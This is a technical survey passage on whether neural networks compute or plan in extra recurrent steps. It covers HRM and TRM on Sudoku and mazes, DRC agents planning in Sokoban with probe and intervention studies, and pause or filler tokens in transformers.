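Wang and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about what happens between loops in their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model has two modules that update at different speeds, by analogy with brain areas that work on different timescales. The slow module is meant to direct the overall strategy while the fast one carries out the detailed search. If the network worked this way, the slow module's state would hold something like a plan.

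HRM has 27 million parameters, and each module is a transformer of four layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau writes the updates as

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H)$$

where $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ the fast state and $z_H$ the slow one. In the published experiments, the fast module runs twice and then the slow one runs once. Two such cycles make up a segment, which therefore applies 24 layers. The network reads its answer from $z_H$ after each segment and starts the next one from the states it has reached. A full run of 16 segments applies 384 layers.

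Wang and colleagues trained HRM on about 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and about as many 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest routes are over 110 steps long. They also tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. The table gives the percentage HRM solved, along with Jolicoeur-Martineau's results for her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

| Puzzle | Ordinary network, one pass | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
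|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 0.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Hard mazes | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

The ordinary network has as many parameters as HRM but does far less computation, so the comparison shows that HRM's extra computation helps, but not why. The early-2025 language models in the original comparison solved none of the Sudoku puzzles or mazes.

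HRM's halting unit is mostly a way to organise training. In training on Sudoku, it cut the average to fewer than two segments per example. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that accuracy dropped considerably when she removed early stopping from TRM's training, probably because the network then spent too long on each example. HRM never stops early when tested, so its results do not depend on the halting unit giving hard puzzles more time.

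The two speeds do not seem to matter much either. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) replaced both modules with a single eight-layer module that updates at every step, and it did about as well as the original. Jolicoeur-Martineau also cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark. In that analysis, the two-speed design raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0% compared with an ordinary transformer, while training the network to improve its answer over several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%.

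### One small network instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states more simply. The slow state is the current answer, which the output layer can turn into a filled-in Sudoku grid. The fast state is working memory that doesn't correspond to a grid. The network needs both because it has to store its latest answer and some record of how it got there.

TRM's design follows this account. A single two-layer network updates the working memory six times and then the answer once, and it does this three times in each segment. Each segment therefore applies 42 layers, but the Sudoku version without attention has only five million parameters. The network can distinguish the two kinds of update because its input includes the puzzle only for updates to the working memory.

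Comparisons between versions of TRM support this design, at least on Sudoku. Accuracy was 87.4% with this design, 82.4% with separate networks for the two updates, 71.9% with one state instead of two, and 77.6% with the working memory split into six parts. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of states but not on a fixed hierarchy.

Doubling the layers to four and halving the working-memory updates kept the depth about the same but lowered accuracy to 79.5%. Capacity alone can't explain the two-layer version's higher accuracy, since the four-layer version has twice the parameters and does at least as many layer operations. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when trained on only 1,000 puzzles, but she has no theory of why recursion helps so much. If she is right about overfitting, repeating a small network may help by limiting what it can memorise.

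### Does the state settle on the right answer?

HRM's training method assumes that the state reaches a fixed point. Normally, gradient descent has to work out how a weight affected the result at every earlier update. At a fixed point there is a shortcut. If $z^* = F(z^*, x; \theta)$, where $F$ is one update and $\theta$ the weights, then

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

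$J$ describes how much of a small change in the state remains after one update, and $I$ is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the state were a single number, $(1-J)^{-1}$ would equal $1 + J + J^2 + \dots$, with one term for each update through which the weight has acted. HRM keeps only the first term, so it only has to track the last update of each module. This is a fair approximation when little of a change remains. The correct factor is 1.11 if 10% remains and 2 if half remains, while HRM uses 1 in both cases.

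Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM gets close enough to a fixed point for this to work. The method treats the state as settled after only four module updates, and even in the longer example that Wang and colleagues plot, both states are still changing. When she let TRM's training signal pass through a whole round of seven updates, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4%. She also tried forcing the network to a fixed point, but this made it slower and less accurate, so reaching one is evidently not what makes these networks good at Sudoku.

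Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's state, treating each segment as one update. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the network kept a correct answer once it had found one. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it did so only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed to fill in a single blank cell. It had trained only on hard puzzles, so it had little practice with nearly complete grids. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

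Ren and Liu also found that progress on an individual puzzle is usually sudden. After a quick early improvement, the error stays about the same for many segments and then drops to zero almost immediately. In other cases, the state settles at a fixed point whose answer is wrong. For one puzzle, they mapped the area around a right and a wrong fixed point. The state moved towards whichever was closer, and if it started near the wrong one, it could stay there for many segments or permanently. They conclude that HRM guesses, in the sense that it keeps the first fixed point it reaches.

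Ren and Liu counted rule violations to see why a wrong answer might be stable. Each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box counts as one violation, so a row with three 7s has two. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. To reach the solution from there, the state would have to pass through grids with slightly more violations. A process that only reduced violations would be stuck, although they caution that it is too early to say HRM works like this.

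If the outcome depends on where the state starts, several attempts should do better than one. Ren and Liu gave HRM nine additional versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, for instance by swapping 3s and 7s. They took a majority vote among the runs in which the halting unit signalled that it had finished. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using ten saved versions of the network from the same training run gave 64.2%, and combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

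HRM's improvement with several attempts is weak evidence that it guesses, because a vote helps almost any procedure that makes different mistakes on different attempts. A sudden solution isn't decisive either, because a conventional solver that tries a digit, follows its consequences and backtracks may also be far from the answer until it picks the right digit. But such a solver keeps trying alternatives until it succeeds, whereas HRM's state often barely changes during the plateau and sometimes stops at a grid that breaks the rules. This is good evidence against a systematic search, and therefore against the idea that the slow module directs one. HRM could still be using a cruder process that repeatedly repairs an answer and can get stuck.

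### Changing HRM's states

A more detailed study by Rodrigues and Kang, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), also found that a transformer with a single looped state matched HRM on hard Sudoku, and even did slightly better. Networks that processed the puzzle only once still had over 30 cells wrong.

They then changed the released model's two states while it ran. On Sudoku, the slow state clearly holds the developing answer. Setting it to zero at the first segment lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and at the last segment by 26.0. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered that share by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. A slow state copied from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's given digits. These experiments support Jolicoeur-Martineau's account, in which the slow state is a draft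 of the answer.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the process as gradual refinement, while Ren and Liu saw sudden jumps, but averaging may explain the difference. If four puzzles are solved suddenly after 2, 5, 9 and 14 segments, their average error falls in four steps, and with hundreds of puzzles the curve looks smooth. Ren and Liu found a smooth average but sudden changes on single puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang's curves are also averages, so they don't show that a typical puzzle improves steadily.

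The two states have different roles on mazes. Most of the route appears after the first update. From the fifth segment on, replacing the fast state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment. The fast state therefore seems to carry the route for most of the run, and the slow state seems to become important at the output. A fixed division in which the slow state plans and the fast state executes doesn't fit both tasks.

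Probes could read many properties from both states, including whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule (about 88% accuracy) and whether a maze route was valid (up to 95.7%). However, a probe can score well on yes-or-no questions like these if one answer is much more common. To test whether HRM uses the information, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction in the state that each probe relied on. This did no more damage than removing a random direction. The network may not use the information, or it may store it in several places, so that removing one direction isn't enough.

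They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. Nobody has yet found a small part of HRM's state that represents, say, a broken rule and causes the network to correct it.

The maze results come closest to showing lookahead, because the task requires the shortest route, not just any valid one. A network that solves it must somehow favour shorter routes. A probe also predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether the route in the slow state was the shortest. But HRM outputs the whole route, so a route in its state is a draft of its current answer. Showing lookahead would require finding competing routes or their lengths in the state and changing the network's choice by altering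 them.

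## Do game-playing networks look ahead when given extra steps before they move?

Unlike the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a game-playing network outputs only one move at a time. If its state contains a move it will make 30 turns from now, that move is not part of the current output, and researchers can change the move in the state to see whether the current output changes.

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly with Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a grid of walls and open floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A push can also ruin a level less obviously, by blocking a passage that another box will need 20 moves later. Sokoban is a common test of planning because the right first push depends on what has to happen afterwards.

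### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from reward alone. Their network gains points for finishing a level and for each box on a target, and loses a little for every move. It is not trained on solutions, unlike the maze networks, which learned from correct routes. It also has no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure.

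The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) keeps a state with the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for every square. A ConvLSTM layer updates each square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbours. DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times before every move:

$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded image of the board at move $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous move. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), applies nine layers in sequence per move. Because the state carries over, a computation unfinished at one move can continue at the next.

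In a thinking step, the network receives the same image again, and its chosen move has no effect on the game. For DRC(3,3), six thinking steps add 54 layers of sequential computation before the first real move.

Guez and colleagues generated levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer wall. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a deep ordinary network and 84% for a network with a built-in module for imagining future positions. On the harder "medium" set, giving the DRC networks up to ten thinking steps before the first move raised their success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without a board-shaped state did not improve with extra steps.

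The size of this gain depends on how Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels. They kept levels that a small DRC, with its state erased after every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. The set therefore favours levels where carrying computation over from one move to the next helps, and the gain may be smaller on Sokoban levels in general.

A network can perform well without repeating layers within a move. When trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1), which runs nine separate layers once each, reached 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). On the easier levels, a single layer that ran nine times per move did worse than either. But all these networks carry their state from move to move, so the comparison does not show that they could manage without any extra steps.

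### Which levels gain from thinking steps?

Guez and colleagues judged planning only by the network's behaviour. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, to find out why extra steps help. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps the rate fell slightly, a case of overthinking.

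Levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. However, the number of thinking steps it needed was barely related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on the same level. As with the Sudoku networks and their backtracks, this suggests that the network either searches differently from A* or doesn't search.

On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. In one such level, it first pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked another box's path to its target while trying to move a third. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left every path open.

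Extra steps can also make the agent perform worse. In another level, it took a longer route with thinking steps than without them, and it could no longer solve one level from a different collection when given 32 or more steps.

The benefit of extra steps emerged mostly within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then stayed level on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was learning by itself when to take extra time.

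### Walking in circles

The network has no action for standing still, but it can delay by walking. It sometimes walks in a small loop back to its starting square without touching a box. Each move lowers the score by 0.1 points, so training should discourage these loops unless they bring some benefit.

Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 loops on the medium levels, and most began within the first five moves. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Most loops therefore seem to be useful because they give the agent more time to compute, and the moves themselves seem to matter little.

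Another experiment supports this. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could stand still, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still, while the total time they spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. This resembles adaptive computation time, with the penalty for a move acting as the ponder cost, although the network has no halting unit. It also doesn't seem to represent whether the agent is in a loop, because a probe trained to detect this did poorly.

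### Reading the plan

To see what changes during the extra steps, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe on the network's state. For each square, the probe predicts which way a box will next leave that square, if one will. On hard levels, its F1 score, which penalises both false predictions and missed pushes, was 86.4%, and it predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

As the network took more thinking steps, the predicted routes became longer and matched the agent's later pushes better. The match also improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. This comparison is less convincing than the experiments in which the agent stood still, because the score had more room to improve in loops, where it started at 51% compared with 68% in the other games.

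A better match also doesn't necessarily mean a better solution, because the probe predicts what the agent will do, whether or not that solves the level. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five moves of each game out of the probe's training data, so some of the early errors could come from states that the probe had not learned to decode.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a separately trained DRC(3,3). For each square, their probes predicted the next push from it and the direction from which the player would next step onto it. A probe that read only one square's part of the network's state did far better than one that read the board itself, so the network must have computed much of this information. The predictions improved steadily over five thinking steps, or 15 passes through the layers.

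Bush and colleagues also watched individual plans form in levels designed for the purpose. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one example, the state first contained a short route that couldn't work and later a longer one that could. In others, the network changed which box it would push to which target. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

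The decoded plans and the benefit from thinking steps also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the network saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from five thinking steps. This is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together early in training.

### Changing the plan

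Editing the network's state gives stronger evidence that it uses its plan. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded at each layer, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

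| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results of random edits to the player's route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so the clearest contrast is in layer 3 for the box's route. After an edit, the decoded plan also tended to show the long route, as expected if the edit changed the plan and not just the next move. But Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every move, so the results don't show that a single edit is enough to redirect a whole game.

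When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction of a push on ordinary hard levels, the agent followed the new direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. Editing the player's planned path had much less effect (20.7% by the same measure), which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

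When the editing stopped, the agent usually found a better plan and followed that instead. The network therefore keeps revising its plan as it plays.

### A plan that grows from both ends

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the weights produce such a plan. The network's three layers have 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels are readable without a probe. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Taufeeque and colleagues call such channels path channels.

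The plan grows through small tables of weights called kernels, which pass activity from one square to the next. A small example shows the idea. Suppose part of a level looks like this, and the player can reach whichever side of the box it needs:

| A (box) | B | wall |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | wall |
| D | E | target |

The image of the board starts the process by activating "down" and "right" at A, since the box could go either way. It also activates "right" at E, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target. The kernels then extend these marks in rounds:

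| Round | Squares marked "down" | Squares marked "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A, E |
| 1 | A, C | A, B, D, E |
| 2 | A, C | A, D, E |
| 3 | A, C | D, E |

In round 1, forward kernels extend "down" from A to C and "right" from A to B. A backward kernel extends "right" from E to D, since a box at E could have been pushed there from D. The segment from A to C now connects to the segment from D to E, because a push down from C puts the box on D.

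The route through B leads into a wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the kernels that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it. In round 2 this cancels "right" at B, and in round 3 it cancels "right" at A. Different directions on the same square also suppress each other, so once "down" at A is stronger, it removes what is left of "right". The finished plan is down, down, right, right.

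The real network is more complicated, with several channels for each direction and the computation spread over its layers. It also has separate channels for pushes more than about ten moves away, so it can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The procedure meets the definition of lookahead because extending "down" from A to C represents where a push would put the box, and a wall at the far end of a route can change the route's first push. Extra steps help because each round extends the plan by only a short distance.

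Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main parts of this account by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous move, so the network had to rebuild it from the current image. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%. The plan therefore has to build up over several moves.

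To test backtracking, the researchers changed the negative numbers at obstacles to positive ones. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers there also help to choose between directions. In one level, the altered network planned a route through a wall.

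### Settling in and rules of thumb

Thinking steps might help for reasons other than looking ahead. When a level begins, the network's state contains nothing about the board, and one image may not be enough to fill it in properly. The extra steps could then help by giving the network more time to encode the board, which would be useful for any task.

The simpler recurrent network that gained nothing from thinking steps is only weak evidence against the warm-up explanation, since it may not have learned anything worth refining. The loops don't settle it either, because a warm-up would also be most useful in the first few moves. Better evidence is that levels with longer solutions tended to need more thinking steps. All the levels have the same size and number of boxes, so a general warm-up should take about as long on each.

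The path channels make warm-up less of a rival to looking ahead as an explanation, because much of what settles in the state is a set of future pushes. To measure how much of the gain depends on these channels, one could hold them constant during the thinking steps while the rest of the state changed. If the agent still solved more levels than it does without thinking steps, warm-up would explain at least part of the improvement.

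When interventions change the agent's decoded plans, its route changes too. The plans therefore influence its moves, rather than only predicting where learned rules of thumb, such as pushing the nearest box towards the nearest free target, will lead it.

The network's weights show that rules of thumb help to build the plan. Kernels that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the network tries going straight first. It also picks whichever route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. Normally both routes start from nothing, so the shorter one tends to connect first and the rule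 works well.

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting how good each one is and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. The 2025 paper shows that the network's state represents competing routes at the same time, and it likens the strength of each route's activity to a value. That strength does not reflect the route's length, even though every move loses points. The network therefore chooses between routes it could take, but by a cruder standard than the reward it was trained on.

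On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for an internal plan is strong, but calling the network a mesa-optimizer also depends on treating the strength of a route as a learned goal, which is more debatable.

### How far the result extends

More thinking steps cannot extend the plan indefinitely. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag corridors. It solved them up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it had. The later study found that the limit was signal strength, because activity in the path channels fades with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain the state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25.

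The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square can also change the agent's plan for no apparent reason.

The algorithm may also depend heavily on the architecture. A DRC's state has the same layout as the board, and its layers pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, just as boxes move one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the solution is stable across training runs of this design. A language model has no such grid, and its state could represent a plan differently or not at all.

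An ordinary deep network trained on Sokoban can form a plan without extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could decode its future pushes about as well as the DRC's (an F1 score of 84.5%), although it keeps no state between moves and has to work out the plan again each time. It had more than twice as many parameters as the DRC but solved 59% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 77%. The DRC plausibly does better because it can continue an unfinished plan, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

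There is less evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs that a DRC plans in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and cite separate work that found lookahead in a chess network. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

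## When do pause tokens improve a transformer's answers?

The Sokoban network can use thinking steps because each one updates the same state. In a transformer, a pause token instead adds one more vector to every layer. The model can use that vector to collect information from the question and help produce the answer, but it doesn't have to do anything useful with it. Goyal and colleagues thought a model might ignore the pauses. Whether it does seems to depend mostly on its training.

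### Training with pauses

Language models usually train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from questions with known answers. Goyal and colleagues trained models with pause tokens in pretraining only, in fine-tuning only, in both stages or in neither.

Ordinary text has no marked questions and answers, so there is no obvious place for a delay in pretraining. Goyal and colleagues inserted pause tokens at random positions, enough to fill 10% of a 2,048-token sequence, and then cut the sequence back to its original length. They ignored the model's prediction wherever the next token was a pause, so the model never learned to produce pauses itself. For example, if two pauses follow "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", the predictions at "sat" and at the first pause don't count, and the model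 has to predict "on" at the second pause.

During fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues appended 10 or 50 pause tokens to each question and trained the model only on the answer. At test time, they appended the same number.

All the models processed 200 billion tokens in pretraining. For the models pretrained with pauses, a tenth of those tokens were pauses, so they trained on 10% less real text, which put them at a slight disadvantage.

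### Pauses in one stage or both

The table shows the one-billion-parameter model's scores as percentages, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. Where fine-tuning included pauses, it shows the better of the results for 10 and 50 pauses, which biases those columns slightly upward.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
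| Common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Everyday physics (PhysicalIQA) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
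| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The gain on SQuAD was by far the largest. Goyal and colleagues report it as 18 points, though the averages in their table differ by 19.5. Most of the other gains were modest, and the one-point gain on GSM8k was about the size of the variation between runs.

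Adding pauses only in fine-tuning helped on about five tasks, usually by less than adding them in pretraining too, and lowered the score in maths. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining leads a model to answer quickly, and that a short period of fine-tuning can't undo this. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to the questions given to a model that had never trained with pauses brought no gain.

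The variant with pauses only in pretraining gets no extra computation at test time, so its gains come from better training. On SQuAD, it gained only 2 points of the full 19.5-point improvement, so the rest depends on pauses added after pretraining. On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, it achieved most of the improvement.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of test-time computation, because the best model was also fine-tuned with pauses. It does drastically worse when the pauses are removed only at test time. But fine-tuning never taught it to answer directly after a question, so it would probably do badly even if the pauses didn't help it compute the answer. Reducing the number of pauses is a fairer test. With half as many at test time as in fine-tuning, the model still did better than a model without pauses.

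A smaller model, with 130 million parameters, improved on only six tasks, not including SQuAD. This is the opposite of what one would expect if pauses simply made up for a lack of capacity. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have too few weights to do many different things with the additional vectors.

### How many pauses, and at what cost?

The best number of pauses depends on the task. On GSM8k, accuracy was 8.5% with 10 pauses and 7.7% with 50, which is hardly better than with no pauses. The best number was also 10 on CommonSenseQA, but it was 50 on SQuAD and both sets of factual questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some number, the pauses may overwhelm the attention mechanism.

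On SQuAD, the first 10 pause tokens accounted for 15.3 of the 19.5 points gained, and the next 40 added only 4.2. One would expect this if pause tokens helped partly by redirecting attention.

Putting pauses before the question also helped, but it raised the SQuAD score only to 44.0%, compared with 55.9% for pauses after the question. Pauses at the front could use information from the question because, in these experiments, the question and pause tokens could attend to each other in both directions. Most language models don't allow this, since a token can't attend to anything that comes after it.

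Goyal and colleagues also compared pause tokens with other uses of the same computation. Adding ten pauses after a 100-token question increases the number of vectors by 10%, which takes about as much computation as adding 10% more layers, or 2.4 layers in a 24-layer model. They estimate that the same computation would allow two extra layers or three extra attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention). They argue that neither would raise a score by 18 points, because gains of that size usually require a much larger model.

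They did not train these alternatives, and the calculation overstates the advantage of pauses. Ten pauses raised the SQuAD score by about 15 points, but the full gain required 50, which on a 100-token question used as much computation as 12 additional layers. A model with 36 layers instead of 24 would be a much stronger baseline, and without that comparison we can't conclude from the SQuAD result that pauses are a better use of computation than depth.

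### Dots in place of written reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used artificial tasks where they knew what the extra tokens would have to compute. In one task, 3SUM, the model receives a list of numbers and must determine whether any three add up to zero. The addition treats each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 3 gives 0.

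Suppose the task is to find three numbers that sum to zero in the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27. One way is to add every pair and check whether the list contains the number that would bring the sum to zero.

| Pair | Sum | Number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A, C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A, D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B, C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B, D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
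| C, D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to zero. A written chain of thought for this example lists the six sums and then the answer. No sum depends on another, so the model could compute them in parallel, one at each dot. At each dot, one layer would add a pair, and the next would look for a number that brings the total to zero. At the answer token, the model would then only have to check whether it had found such a number at any dot.

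Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer (34 million parameters, four layers) on 10 million examples, half with written sums and half with dots in their place. On problems with 12 three-digit numbers, the model got 100% right when it had only dots before the answer. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it made five times as many passes through its data. Both models succeeded with six numbers. With eight numbers, dots helped only when each number had at least six digits.

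To test whether the dots contributed to the answer, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on 14 numbers with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots. This fits the pairwise method, since 14 numbers form only 91 pairs. In a version easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough. The vectors at the dots therefore seem to contain results that the answer depends on, but only when the problem is too hard to solve without dots.

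In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but every digit in the input has been shifted by some amount. The last input token is a key that identifies which of ten sets of shifts to undo, so the model can't recover the original numbers while reading the shifted ones. After the key, the written reasoning lists each shifted number followed by the original, while the filler version repeats the shifted numbers with a dot after each. In the best of five runs, the model got 95.1% right with written reasoning, 93.6% with the filler and 78.7% with neither. The filler probably helps here mainly by giving the model extra positions for computation after the key.

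These results show that a model can use meaningless tokens for real computation, but neither task involves lookahead, any more than parity does.

### Learning to use the dots

The 3SUM model succeeded only because its training included suitable written reasoning. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots.

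They also tried a chain of thought closer to how a person might work. It adds the first digits of three numbers at a time and goes on to the remaining digits only if the result is zero. In the example, the first digits of A, B and C add up to 8, so it drops that triple. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 0, so it goes on to their remaining digits. This saves work, but each step now depends on an earlier result, and a row of dots can't pass results along in this way.

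In eight of nine runs, models trained on this reasoning, mixed with examples containing dots, did not learn to use the dots. The model from the ninth run got over 95% right on lists of ten numbers, but it still got 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them. To benefit from the dots, a model would have had to discover a parallel method from examples of a sequential one.

Pfau and colleagues expected this to limit the use of dots in ordinary language models, because in most reasoning that people write, each step builds on the last. The commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots. More recent large models benefit without special training, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

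Pause tokens also seem to affect whether training can find a solution to parity. Two layers are enough in principle, but London and Kanade (2025) report in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

### A pause after every token

Goyal's and Pfau's results are early and come from small models. More recent experiments have trained models with pauses differently, and some of Goyal's conclusions have not held up. For example, pauses can help a model that was originally trained without them. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma models, with two and four billion parameters, on ordinary text with one to three pauses after every token. The pauses improved the models' predictions even with the usual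 training loss. Galashov and colleagues think their result may differ from Goyal's because they placed pauses regularly, gave each pause in a row its own vector, and assigned all the pauses in a row the same position in the text.

Galashov and colleagues also let the model decide when to answer. At each step it can either predict the next token or output a special "don't know", which gives it another pause. Suppose the model would give the right token a probability of 0.2 immediately and 0.6 after one pause, and outputs "don't know" with probability 0.75. Its overall chance of being right is then

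$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

Training raises this overall probability, so the loss depends on a weighted average, as in adaptive computation time. Although there is no ponder cost, the model often answers before the last pause.

For the four-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three pauses and the usual loss, and 10.13 when the model could choose. Three repetitions gave almost identical figures. The choice mattered less on GSM8k, where accuracy was 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with ordinary pauses and 53.9% when the model could choose.

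In another comparison, the two-billion-parameter model was trained without pauses on sequences containing four times as much real text, to match the training computation of a model with three pauses. It still predicted text worse than a model with the new loss and just one pause, so more training computation doesn't explain the gain. But the model without pauses got no extra computation at test time, so the pauses may still help by adding capacity.

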